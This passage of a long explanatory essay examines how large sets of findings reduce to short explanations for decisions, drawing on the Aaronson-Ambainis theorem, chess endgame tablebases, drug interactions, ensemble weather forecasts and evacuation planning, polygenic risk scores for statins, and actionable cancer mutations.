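Suppose we stop once the variance falls below 0.003. We read switch 4 first, which cuts the variance to 0.01. Next we read switch 1, which is tied with switch 2. If switch 1 is off, switch 2 no longer matters and the variance drops to 0.0025, so we stop after two reads. If switch 1 is on, switch 2 matters more than before and the variance rises to 0.0125, so we need a third read. We don't read switch 3 in either case.

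One read can increase the remaining uncertainty, but this cannot go on for long. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) uses the same accounting as Aaronson and Ambainis, in which each read lowers the expected sum of the remaining influences by exactly the influence of the finding that was read. In the example, the sum starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.05 after switch 4 is read. After switch 1 is read, the sum is either 0.01 or 0.05, with an average of 0.03, which is lower than 0.05 by switch 1's influence of 0.02.

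The sum starts no higher than *d* and can't fall below zero. If every finding we read has an influence of at least *w*, the expected number of reads is at most *d*/*w*. The theorem gives a *w* that depends on the degree and the tolerance but not on the number of findings. If the number of findings rises from a thousand to a billion while the degree stays the same, the limit on reads doesn't change.

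That limit can still be enormous. Suppose a quantum computer reads its input once, and we want to estimate its probability of answering yes to within 0.1 for 90% of inputs. Turturean's simplest formula gives a limit of more than 10²⁶ reads. Using his sharper guarantee in the same argument lowers the limit to about 2 × 10¹⁴. These are upper limits, and the dial needed only two or three reads, but they give no assurance to a person who can absorb only ten findings.

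Huffstutler and colleagues give a better limit when the answer is a definite yes or no. If a fixed fraction of all inputs is relevant and a quantum computer can answer with *Q* reads, an ordinary one can answer correctly for all but a fraction ε of the relevant inputs with a number of reads proportional to *Q*⁶/ε². They had explored this route with AI help for four months without finding one essential ingredient, which Turturean's proof supplied, so their earlier ideas are a real example of complementary information.

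### Short explanations for most cases

Blanc and colleagues describe the proof in terms of the size of a *certificate*, which is close to the size of an explanation. A certificate for a particular case is a set of findings that settles the answer whatever the other findings are. Suppose a fraction μ of cases have the answer yes. Let the median yes case have a certificate of *m*₁ findings and the median no case a certificate of *m*₀. Then some finding has an influence of at least μ(1 − μ)/(*m*₀*m*₁).

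Suppose half the answers are yes and three findings are typically enough to settle either answer. Changing some single finding would then reverse the answer in at least one case in 36, even if there were millions of findings. If typical cases have short explanations, some of those explanations must share findings.

The two answers to a yes-or-no question can need explanations of very different sizes. Under one of a family of rules that Turturean discusses, a system has 32 groups of five parts and fails if all five parts in any group are broken. Five broken parts in one group are enough to explain a failure, but showing that the system works requires pointing to a working part in each of the 32 groups.

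Rare cases can also need long explanations when typical ones don't. In another of Turturean's examples, the answer is yes if fact 1 is true or if all the other facts are true. With 20 facts, a person who reads them in order needs fewer than two on average. If fact 1 is true, the answer is yes, and if it is false, the next false fact makes the answer no. But in about one case in a million, fact 1 is false and the other 19 are true, so the person must read all 19 to justify a yes.

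The theorem covers most cases, but the rare ones it leaves out may be the most important. Aaronson and Ambainis describe a problem that a program can answer correctly almost every time by always saying no, without reading any of the input. If yes meant a fatal reaction to a medicine, the program would be useless because it would miss every such reaction.

Even when every case has a short explanation, different cases may need different findings. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a patient determine which of 1,024 trial results applies to her, and that result determines her treatment. Her doctor needs 11 findings, ten about her and one from the trials. All 1,024 results matter to some patients, but each matters to only about one patient in a thousand. An eleventh fact about the patient would double the number of relevant trial results but add only one finding to her explanation. This is the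 best case for the claim that explanations stay small, as long as someone can search all the trial results for her.

The theorem concerns only how many findings are read, and working out which one to read next may take an enormous calculation. Aaronson and Ambainis could make their procedure fast only by assuming that ordinary computers can efficiently solve a class of counting problems, which most computer scientists doubt.

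The theorem also assumes that findings behave like independent fair coin flips. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) shows that this version is equivalent to versions with biased coins, so Turturean's proof extends to them, though its guarantees weaken as one side of the coin becomes rare. But real findings often follow patterns that independent coins almost never produce. For example, Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers, depends on a sequence that repeats at regular intervals. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem does not affect this algorithm.

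The theorem's conclusion about quantum computers also does not extend from yes-or-no questions to searches, where the answer is an object with certain properties. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem with random inputs that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads than any ordinary computer. So the theorem is more useful for choosing between two treatments than for designing a new one.

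### Chess endings that nobody can explain briefly

In a chess ending, a player has at most a few dozen legal moves and often only a handful, so about five bits can identify the best one. For positions with few enough pieces, programmers have built *endgame tables*, which give the result of perfect play. A program builds a table by working backwards from checkmates to the positions from which a player can force one. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes five months of computing to produce one set of tables for all positions with seven pieces.

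The reasons for a winning chess move can run to hundreds of moves. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, in 2012 tables revealed a forced mate in 549 moves. Marc Bourzutschky, a researcher on chess endings, examined the eight-piece endings without pawns, and the longest solution he found took 584 moves. Some people had expected the eight-piece record to exceed 1,000.

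A single line of 549 moves does not fully justify the first move, because the opponent could reply differently at every step and the player needs an answer to each reply. No single move in the line is a sufficient reason for the first one either, because a mistake at move 300 may forfeit the win.

A player who trusts the table has a much shorter explanation: this move forces mate and the alternatives don't. The number of moves to mate is a summary number, and the player can win by following it down to zero. But it depends on more findings than anyone could check by hand. Lichess' *Op1* announces public tables for some eight-piece positions, and these tables take up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 trillion bytes.

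Without a tablebase, even a strong chess program may be unable to justify the right assessment. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position in which a program working at full speed rates Black as only slightly better, although Black has a forced win. Someone using that program to analyse the position might conclude that Black had no win.

Some long lines can be explained without following them to the end. Bourzutschky studied eight-piece endings in which two opposing pawns block each other. A pawn can free itself only by capturing an enemy piece, which leaves seven pieces and a position whose result is already in a table. A player who knows that the seven-piece ending is won needs to explain only how to reach it. Mathematicians similarly save effort by relying on an earlier theorem instead of proving it again.

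The records are poor evidence about ordinary endings, for which players have useful rules of thumb. Bourzutschky's 584-move position contains two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen only if a pawn has turned into a bishop. A tournament player could ignore most wins of this length, because either side may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Nobody has proved that the longest wins have no short explanation, and someone may yet find a principle that explains hundreds of moves at once.

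### Pairs and triples of drugs

Doctors face a more common kind of combination when a patient takes several drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of possible two-drug interactions. But a doctor deciding whether to add an eleventh drug has only ten new pairs to consider, and most of them are usually harmless.

Doctors can predict many of the dangerous drug pairs from what each drug does alone, so they don't have to learn them all one by one. Aspirin and the blood thinner warfarin each make bleeding more likely, so taking both is riskier than taking either alone. Some other drugs slow the liver's breakdown of warfarin, which then builds up in the blood. Someone who knows such facts about each of 20 drugs can work out the effects of many of the 190 possible pairs, and the number of facts to learn grows with the number of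 drugs rather than the number of pairs.

Prescribing software can check every pair of drugs and show an alert when it finds a known interaction. Doctors often override these alerts, and may have good reason to. A doctor may already know about the interaction and have arranged blood tests to watch for it. But if 19 in 20 alerts changed nothing, a doctor might stop reading them and miss the one that matters.

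A list of pairs can also understate the danger of three drugs taken together. Ten drugs make 120 triples, and 20 make 1,140. One well-known triple can injure the kidneys, which need enough pressure in their tiny filters to clean the blood. A diuretic lowers that pressure by removing fluid from the body. An anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen can lower it by narrowing the vessels that lead into the filters, and a drug that blocks the hormone angiotensin lowers it by widening the vessels that lead out.

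A patient's kidneys may tolerate two of these drugs but fail when she adds the third, especially if she is frail or dehydrated. Software that checks her prescriptions only in pairs could rate every pair as acceptable and never warn her doctor about taking all three together.

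## Weather forecasts: one probability, many users with different thresholds

Weather forecasters deal with far more interactions than a doctor checking three drugs. Temperature, wind and moisture all affect one another, and a small error in measuring them today can become a large error in next week's forecast. Forecasters therefore run a forecast many times and count how often each outcome occurs. The resulting probability can be all a person needs to know about the weather to make a decision, even if it comes from thousands of runs.

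### Cheap runs and better hurricane forecasts

Forecasters call such a set of runs an *ensemble* and each run a *member*. Traditionally, each member starts from a slightly different estimate of the current weather, and a supercomputer uses the laws of physics to calculate what would happen next. If hurricane-force winds reach a town in 6 of 50 members, the estimated probability is 12%.

Each ensemble member is a complete scenario, so the count already allows for interactions between events. Suppose a hospital must move its patients only if the power fails and the backup generator floods. If each event has a 10% chance, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 10%. An ensemble that covered both events could estimate that chance by counting the members in which both happen. The hospital's manager wouldn't have to understand how wind and flooding affect each other.

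The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used 50 members, or separate model runs, in its ensemble forecasts since December 1996, according to Leutbecher's *Ensemble size* (2017). ECMWF (2025) describes running them four times a day on a 9-kilometre grid. Physics-based ensembles have stayed small because each run needs so much computing. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh (2024) puts their usual maximum at 100 members and considers 1,000 or more infeasible.

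AI models learn from past weather instead of solving the physical equations, so each run takes far less computing. In July 2025 the European centre added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, though on a coarser grid. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a hurricane model that produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. One 15-day run takes less than a minute on a specialised chip. All the scenarios start from the same estimate of the current weather, and small random changes to the model at every six-hour step make them diverge.

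The hurricane model is accurate as well as cheap to run. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. Five days ahead, its average error in a storm's position was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, in the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately at five days than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

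Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October 2026. More than three days earlier, Google's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that the European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

However, AI weather models have persistently underestimated the strength of tropical storms, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). A thousand runs of a model with this fault would give a precise but misleadingly low probability of hurricane-force winds.

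### When to act on a probability

Suppose a fruit grower can protect her orchard against frost for $3,000, and frost would destroy $100,000 of fruit if she left it unprotected. If the probability of frost is *q*, doing nothing costs her $100,000 × *q* on average, while protecting always costs $3,000. So she should protect the orchard whenever *q* is above 3%.

In general, if protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, a person should protect when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when

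*q* > *C*/*L*

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives this rule and adapts it to incomplete protection by counting in *L* only the loss that protection would prevent. If the grower would still lose $40,000 of fruit after protecting, protection prevents a $60,000 loss and her threshold rises to 5%. Someone who especially dreads a large loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

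Richardson found only a few studies of real decisions, which put the threshold at 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads.

The grower needs only one number from the ensemble, the chance of frost. "There is a 6% chance of frost, and protecting the crop pays above 3%" is a complete explanation with two considerations. It would be just as short if the 6% came from 50,000 ensemble members instead of 50.

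She does need the probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that frost follows about 6% of the forecasts that give it a 6% chance. Forecasters can check this against past forecasts and correct a consistent bias. She also has to know which event the number refers to. A 6% chance of frost in the nearest town may be a poor guide to an orchard in a cold valley.

A yes-or-no forecast would be even shorter but would impose one threshold on everybody. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of whether at least a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. A single model run was useless to people with thresholds below about 20% or above 60%. Probabilities from the ensemble helped a much wider range of people, because each could apply their own threshold.

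### How many members are enough

When an event has probability *p*, the estimate from *m* independent members has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. At a probability of 30%, the typical error is about 6.5 percentage points with 50 members and 1.4 with 1,000.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an ensemble of *m* members, Ferro, of the University of Reading's meteorology department, gives the expected score as that of an infinitely large ensemble plus a constant divided by *m*. The constant depends on the forecasts but not on *m*, so extra members soon add little, as with other repeated signals about one question.

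Experiments with real ensembles show the same pattern. *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble* (2024) found that rain forecasts were clearly worse with 20 members or fewer, but improved little beyond about 80. Leutbecher's *How many ensemble members are desirable?* reports that doubling an ensemble from 50 to 100 members improves a related score by only about 1%. By his formula, even infinitely many members would improve it by less than 2%.

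People with very low thresholds can gain much more than these averages show. Suppose a chemical plant manager can spend $1,000 to prevent $1 million of hurricane damage to equipment, so her threshold is 0.1%. If the true probability of hurricane-force winds is 0.5%, she should protect the equipment, because doing nothing would cost $5,000 on average. But there is a 78% chance that none of 50 ensemble members shows such winds, and she would then see no reason in the forecast to act. With 1,000 members, that chance falls below 1%.

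A person with a threshold of 30% has much less to gain. An error of a few points changes her choice only when the true probability is close to 30%, and then protecting and doing nothing are almost equally good.

*Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems* (Richardson, 2001) reached the same conclusion for extreme events that are hard to predict. Users with low thresholds gain significantly when an ensemble grows from 50 to 100 members, and may gain much more beyond that, even though the Brier score barely improves. Alet and colleagues found this benefit in practice. For a user with a threshold of 0.1%, their 1,000-member forecasts of hurricane-force winds seven days ahead were worth more than 50-member forecasts five days ahead.

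The probabilities that these people rely on are the hardest to check. Even if forecasts of a 0.1% chance are accurate, the event will happen only about ten times in 10,000 such forecasts. Large ensembles also produce extremes that smaller ones never contained. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes an AI ensemble of 7,424 members. On 30% of the world's land, it produced heatwaves more intense than statisticians would predict by extrapolating from smaller physics-based ensembles. Anyone preparing for the worst case should know about these heatwaves if they are physically possible, but they could also be errors in the AI model that more runs would only repeat.

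### A million people with different thresholds

One person can ignore most findings about the weather, but not everyone can ignore the same ones. Suppose a million people each stand to lose $1,000 in a storm, and the cost of protection varies from person to person, so that their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a new finding raises the probability of the storm from 0.30 to 0.32, the best choice changes for the 20,000 people whose thresholds lie between those values.

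A finding that moved the probability by only one in a million would still change the best choice for about one person. With enough people, almost any finding about the storm matters to somebody, so nobody can discard a finding for the whole population just because it is too small to matter to a typical person.

But the people whose choices change were already close to indifferent. Someone who can protect herself for $310 should do so at a probability of 0.32, because she would otherwise lose $320 on average. The finding therefore saves her an average of $10. Someone with a threshold just above 0.30 saves close to $20, and someone with a threshold just below 0.32 saves almost nothing.

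| New probability (previously 0.30) | People whose best choice changes | Average gain for each of them | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 2,000 | $1 | $2,000 |
| 0.32 | 20,000 | $10 | $200,000 |
| 0.50 | 200,000 | $100 | $20 million |

A change in probability that is ten times as large affects ten times as many people and matters ten times as much to each of them, so the total gain is 100 times as large. For a change of *d*, the average gain per person across the whole population is *L* × *d*²/2. This is why the squared errors in the Brier score have a practical meaning. Richardson notes that the Brier score, when rescaled to compare a forecast with long-run averages, equals the forecast's total value to people with evenly spread thresholds.

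The change in forecast probability from 0.30 to 0.32 can be decision-relevant or not, depending on whose tolerance we use. If each person is willing to overlook $20, the change is relevant to none of them, but it is worth $200,000 to a forecasting agency that serves them all.

Real thresholds are probably bunched at low values, as Richardson's examples suggest. If all million thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, a forecast change from 0.30 to 0.32 would affect nobody, but a change from 0.02 to 0.04 would affect 200,000 people. So the argument that almost any finding matters to somebody is strongest for findings about unlikely disasters.

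The agency has to take account of every finding that could change the probability, but each of the million people still needs only that probability and their own threshold, so no one's explanation gets longer.

### Choices that can be finely adjusted

Some people choose a quantity rather than one of two options. Before a storm, a reservoir manager decides how far to lower the water. If she lowers it too little, the reservoir may overflow, and if she lowers it too far, she wastes water. Near the best level, the harm from a mistake usually grows roughly with the square of its size, so small mistakes do very little harm.

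Suppose a mistake costs $10 times the square of the error in centimetres. Ignoring one finding that would shift the ideal level by *s* centimetres then costs $10 × *s*². If she ignores *n* independent findings of this size, each as likely to raise the ideal level as to lower it, the cost is *n* times as large on average. Ignoring one finding that shifts the level by a centimetre costs $10, and ignoring 400 of them costs $4,000 on average. If all 400 point in the same direction, the error is 400 centimetres and the formula gives a cost of $1.6 million.

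The grower can ignore a small finding when the probability of frost is far from her threshold, but every finding shifts the reservoir manager's ideal level at least slightly. Like the oil company with its 20 items, the manager can lose a lot by judging findings one at a time.

Her tolerance for error still limits how much she has to consider. If she accepts a typical error of 20 centimetres, she can ignore 400 independent findings of one centimetre each, because random shifts mostly cancel out, but only 20 if the shifts are all in the same direction.

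If the effects of the findings can be added together, she needs only the total, which a computer can turn into a recommendation to lower the water by 35 centimetres. Her explanation might consist of the expected rainfall, the space it will need and the cost of wasted water. Four hundred small findings about the storm may all have contributed to the rainfall figure. Ignoring them would lead to a worse decision, but she doesn't need to hear about each one.

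### Evacuation by zone and hour

Hurricane evacuations involve both kinds of choice. An official may first decide whether an area should evacuate. Suppose that evacuating it costs $20 million and would prevent $400 million of harm if the hurricane struck, counting deaths and injuries in money for simplicity. The threshold is then a 5% chance of a strike. In a 50-member ensemble, the estimated probability is 4% if two members show a strike and 6% if three do, so a single run can change the decision. If the true probability is 5%, the estimate's typical error is about 3 percentage points with 50 members and 0.7 with 1,000.

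Better forecasts make it possible to divide this decision into smaller ones. Alet and colleagues calculate the probability of damaging winds at each location, either at a given time or at any point during a longer period. *WeatherNext 3*, Google's newer general weather model, produces hourly forecasts on a grid of 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres. A county with five evacuation zones could in principle tell each zone to start evacuating at one of 24 hours or to stay. With 25 options for each zone, the county would have nearly 10 million possible plans.

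The National Hurricane Center's forecasters blend several models and issue an update every six hours during an active hurricane. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the centre's director, Michael Brennan, says they translate the forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. For example, the centre maps the earliest reasonable time that tropical-storm-force winds could arrive. At any location, there is at most a 10% chance that such winds begin before the time shown. Officials can work backwards from that time to decide when people must leave, rather than receiving a thousand scenarios and choosing among 10 million plans.

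The centre chose the 10% threshold for everybody. It gives an official a single hour to plan around instead of a range of probabilities, but someone responsible for a hospital may want a safer cutoff. Wind is also only part of the decision. Coastal counties in the United States usually base their evacuation zones on *storm surge*, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and Alet and colleagues leave surge forecasts to future work.

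The centre also gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Lowry explains that models can swing from one run to the next, while forecasters prefer gradual changes because expensive decisions depend on the forecast. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, Google's model was more accurate than the official forecast but initially varied much more between runs. An evacuation is hard to reverse, so an official who followed every change might order people out and then call them back.

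Frequent updates add to an official's work even if each explanation stays short. Updates every six hours give the official 20 occasions to reconsider in the five days before landfall, and hourly updates would give 120. With five zones to consider each time, the official would make 600 decisions instead of 100. Software could reduce the number of decisions by alerting the official only when a probability crosses a threshold.

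Finer evacuation choices produce more explanations overall, but the explanation most residents need doesn't get much longer. "Dangerous winds could arrive by midnight, and clearing your zone takes ten hours" is enough to explain why residents of one zone should leave by 2 p.m. People in other zones need only the times for their own zone.

The exception is when one zone's best hour to leave depends on another's. Suppose dangerous winds could arrive in 40 hours, and zone A takes 10 hours to clear and zone B takes 8. If each had its own road, A could wait 30 hours before leaving and B could wait 32. If they share a road that can carry only one zone's traffic at a time, clearing both takes 18 hours, so one zone must start within 22 hours. Residents of the zone that leaves first need a third consideration, that the other zone will need the road later. If five zones shared the road, three considerations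 could still be enough, because the other zones' clearing times can be added into a single figure.

The official who draws up the schedule may have no such shortcut. If the county has several roads that cross, changing one zone's departure time can delay several other zones, and she may need a computer simulation to find a workable plan. She may also have to explain to the people leaving at 3 a.m. why their neighbours can wait until breakfast, which she wouldn't have to do if the whole county left together.

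## Genetic findings in medicine: one risk score, or a drug for each mutation

Genetic findings can affect a medical decision in two ways. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a pill that lowers cholesterol, can use a risk score that adds up the small effects of thousands or even millions of genetic variants, much as a forecaster turns a thousand model runs into one probability. A doctor choosing a cancer drug looks for a particular mutation that a drug can act on. A new finding barely changes the risk score, but it may give a cancer patient a new treatment option.

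### Millions of variants in one score

A *variant* is a place where people's DNA differs. Researchers have compared the DNA of people with and without coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries that causes most heart attacks. *Gene–Air Pollution Interaction in Cardiovascular Disease* reports that these comparisons have linked more than 300 regions of the genome to the disease, each adding only a little to a person's risk. A *polygenic score* combines these effects into one figure. *Pharmacogenomics of Atherosclerotic Plaque* describes the usual method, which weights each variant by its estimated effect and adds up the weights of the copies a person carries.

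Suppose a score uses three variants, and people can inherit zero, one or two copies of each. Each copy of the first raises the odds of disease by 20%, each copy of the second by 10% and each copy of the third by 5%. The weights are the natural logarithms of 1.20, 1.10 and 1.05, which are about 0.182, 0.095 and 0.049. A man with one copy of the first variant and two of the second scores about 0.37. His odds of disease are 1.20 × 1.10 × 1.10, or about 1.45, times those of someone with no copies.

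The score is a summary number like the company's tally of tests, except that the findings have different weights. Researchers usually don't report that a single variant affects a disease unless chance would produce the result only about once in 20 million tests. A score can predict better if it also includes variants that miss this standard, just as the 20 items in the oil company's valuation were worth far more together than separately.

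### How many statin decisions the score changes

British doctors estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with QRISK, a calculator like the one used for aspirin. People with a risk of 10% or more are eligible for a statin. A pilot study added a polygenic score to QRISK for 836 people aged 45 to 64. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, a sceptical review, reanalysed the data and found that eligibility stayed the same for 90% of them. Another 5% rose above the threshold and 5% fell below it, so the number of eligible people didn't change.

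Giving statins to the people who rise above the threshold instead of those who fall below it could still prevent some heart attacks, though probably few, because people who cross the threshold tend to be close to it, as with the storm forecasts. If those who rise end up with a risk of 11%, those who fall end up with 9%, and a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, each exchange of one person for another would prevent 0.005 events over ten years. The 42 exchanges among the 836 participants would prevent about 0.2 events. In a country with 10 million such people, using the same score would prevent about 2,500.

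Other evidence also points to a modest improvement in prediction. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* describes a large study that compared people who later developed the disease with people who didn't. In a pair with one of each, a standard American calculator gave the higher risk to the person who developed the disease 76% of the time, and 78% of the time with a polygenic score added. Among middle-aged white participants in two American studies, the score brought no significant improvement. But it matters more for the roughly 8% of people whose polygenic score goes with more than triple the usual risk.

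Telling people their genetic risk may change more treatment than the calculations suggest. The same review describes MI-GENES, a trial with 203 participants, in which 39% of those who learned their genetic score started a statin, compared with 22% of the others. That 17-percentage-point gap is larger than the share of people who crossed the threshold in the British study. The two studies had different kinds of patients, but one possible explanation is that learning of a genetic risk persuades people to start a statin they could already have had. But several trials that gave people DNA-based risk estimates found no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise.

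Under a guideline issued in March 2026, American doctors should begin to consider treatment at a ten-year risk of 3%, according to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026). For patients between 3% and 5%, they should look for further reasons to treat, one of which is a high polygenic score.

If the decision is still uncertain, a scan that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of disease, can often settle it. For people at intermediate risk and some at borderline risk, Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) advises doctors to recommend treatment if the scan finds any calcium. If it finds none, a patient who prefers to avoid the drug and has no other major risk factor can reasonably wait and repeat the scan in three to seven years. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) notes that this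 use of the scan now has the guideline's strongest level of recommendation.

A patient whose polygenic score first raised the question may therefore get an answer that doesn't mention the score. The score may be more useful to younger people, because inherited risk is present from birth, while the guideline recommends the scan only from age 40 for men and 45 for women.

### What a doctor can tell the patient

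Suppose a man's ten-year risk is 9% by QRISK and 11% when his polygenic score is added. His doctor can tell him that he inherited a higher risk than most people, that this takes him past 10%, and that a statin would lower the risk. He needs only these three facts to understand why she recommends the drug, whether the score uses 300 variants or 3 million.

She cannot tell him which variant led to the recommendation. Suppose he carries several hundred risk-raising copies, each with a weight of 0.02. Removing any one would lower his risk from 11% to 10.8%, and she would still recommend a statin. Removing any six would bring it just below 10%, but no particular six are the reason for the recommendation, because any other six would have the same effect.

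A doctor can explain more to a patient with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder in which a single variant can cause very high cholesterol. The doctor can name the gene, explain how the faulty protein leaves too much cholesterol in the blood, and offer the patient's relatives a test for the same variant. A doctor can't give the man with the polygenic score a similar explanation of cause, and his brother would need a score of his own.

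He may also ask whether the score suits someone of his ancestry. Polygenic scores are several times more accurate in people of European ancestry than in some other groups, because researchers estimated most of the weights from European populations. If the weights are badly estimated for his ancestry, the score will be a poor guide even when it is added up correctly, and including a million more variants would not by itself fix this.

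A high score also does not necessarily mean that a statin will work better for him. In some statin trials, people with the highest genetic risk gained the most from the drug. But Choi, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Predisposition to Coronary Artery Disease*, found that a polygenic score did not predict how well statins worked in a trial of older people. If genes do alter the drug's effect, the doctor will need the score to estimate both the man's risk and the share of it that the statin removes.

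### New drugs for old mutations

A cancer doctor can often identify the one genetic finding that matters for a patient's treatment. Many *targeted drugs* block a protein that a particular mutation has made overactive. Doctors call a mutation or other genetic alteration *actionable* if it helps them choose a treatment.

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, keeps a database called OncoKB that links genetic alterations to drugs and grades the evidence. Its researchers looked up the same 47,271 tumours in the 2017 and 2022 versions, so any difference came from changes in what doctors could do about them. Their paper, *What Proportion of Cancer Patients May Benefit from Precision Oncology?*, reports that the share with an alteration that guides standard treatment rose from 8.9% to 31.6%.

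For years, laboratories could detect a mutation called G12C in the gene *KRAS* in lung tumours, but doctors had no drug that targeted it. The first such drug, sotorasib, raised the share of non-small-cell lung tumours with a top-grade match to a drug by 12 percentage points.

The largest single contributor to the increase was American regulators' approval of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab for tumours with many mutations, whichever genes they are in. The usual threshold is 10 mutations per million letters of DNA. The relevant finding for these patients is a count, so part of the apparent growth in drugs for particular mutations is growth in the use of another summary number.

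More recent figures come from other groups of patients, so they cannot show whether the share has risen since 2022:

- *OKAIN* applied a later version of OncoKB to 10,194 tumours from Chinese patients and found a match with standard treatment in 35.5%.
- *Comprehensive genomic profiling of over 10,000 advanced solid tumors*, whose authors work for the maker of the test, counted drugs approved up to September 2024 and found a match in 29.2% of 11,091 samples.
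- *Operationalizing Next-Generation Sequencing in a Community-Based Academic Cancer Center* gives 29.9% of 251 American patients as of June 2025. Few of them had lung or colorectal cancer, which often have actionable alterations, so the figure is probably low for cancer patients in general.

The best current estimate is therefore about three tumours in ten, or slightly more. Much higher figures usually come from a looser definition. For example, the figure for the 11,091 samples is 92% if every alteration with some therapeutic significance counts.

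The catalogue has kept growing. OncoKB's *Data Release v6.1* (2026) lists 23 treatments in its two highest grades that the database added in 2025. OncoKB's *Data Release v7.1* (2026) adds 57 links between inherited variants and standard treatments. But a new entry does not always make another mutation relevant. Of the 69 gene-guided drugs that Memorial Sloan Kettering researchers counted up to 2022, 29 were follow-on drugs or drugs for cancers that had become resistant. A patient whose mutation already had a drug gains another option, and her doctor must now explain why one drug is better than the other.

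### From a whole genome to one mutation

Hospitals often bring difficult cases to a *molecular tumour board*, a meeting of cancer doctors, pathologists and geneticists who decide which of a tumour's alterations should affect treatment. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* (van Putten, Snaebjornsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch hospital that reads a tumour's entire DNA. Among 600 patients whose type of cancer was known, the median number of actionable findings per patient was one, the average was 1.3 and the maximum was five.

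Reading more of the genome helped less and less. Van Putten and colleagues worked out what smaller tests would have found in the same patients and in another 123 patients whose cancer had an unknown origin.

| Test | Patients with at least one actionable finding |
|---|---|
| 50 genes | 49% |
| 523 genes | 70% |
| Whole genome | 73% |

Testing about ten times as many genes added 21 percentage points, and sequencing the rest of the genome added only three more. The full sequence was more useful for the patients with cancers of unknown origin, because it helped doctors identify the cancer type in 63% of them.

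The tumor board in a Belgian study had more findings to consider. Volders, Aftimos and colleagues (2025) tested 523 genes in 756 patients for *A nationwide comprehensive genomic profiling and molecular tumor board platform*. The median patient had three alterations, and one patient had 30. Of all patients, 81% had an actionable finding and 41% had more than one actionable alteration. The board recommended a treatment for 69%, usually in a clinical trial. The main recommendation was an approved drug for only 58 patients.

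These studies support the view that new drugs can make many more findings relevant without making each patient's explanation longer. When sotorasib appeared, the G12C mutation became relevant to thousands of people, but each needed to know only that their tumour had the mutation, that the drug blocks the resulting protein, and how well it had worked in similar patients. Patients with a different mutation didn't need any of this information.

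Finding no matching drug is harder to explain to a patient than finding one. One mutation is enough to justify a targeted drug, but the conclusion that none of her mutations has a drug depends on every gene the laboratory tested and every entry in the catalogue. In practice she has to trust the search, and the answer can change when a new drug is approved.

### Two actionable mutations in one tumour

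The short explanation is less reliable when a tumour has several actionable alterations, as about a third did in Memorial Sloan Kettering's study. In breast cancer, a mutation in the gene *ESR1* can be a reason to change hormone treatment, while one in *PIK3CA* is a reason to use drugs that block a different growth signal. *ESR1 and PIK3CA circulating tumor DNA (ctDNA) mutation status as predictive biomarkers* recommends discussing patients who have both mutations in a meeting of several specialists, because none of the main trials validated the rule of treating whichever mutation is more common in the tumour's DNA.

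One mutation can also rule out a drug that another finding supports. Some colorectal cancers respond to drugs that block the protein EGFR, but doctors avoid these drugs if the tumour has a mutation in certain *RAS* family genes. In the Dutch study, 21 patients with lung cancer changed targeted drugs after sequencing suggested that their tumours had become resistant. A doctor who looked only for the mutation the original drug targets would have had no reason to switch.

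The Italian trial ROME shows how much work such cases can involve. *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (2025) reports that the trial's board discussed 897 patients in 127 weekly meetings, about seven a week. The board then excluded 472 of them from the trial, for example because a tumour also had a resistance mutation or because an earlier study had shown that the proposed drug didn't work in that type of cancer.

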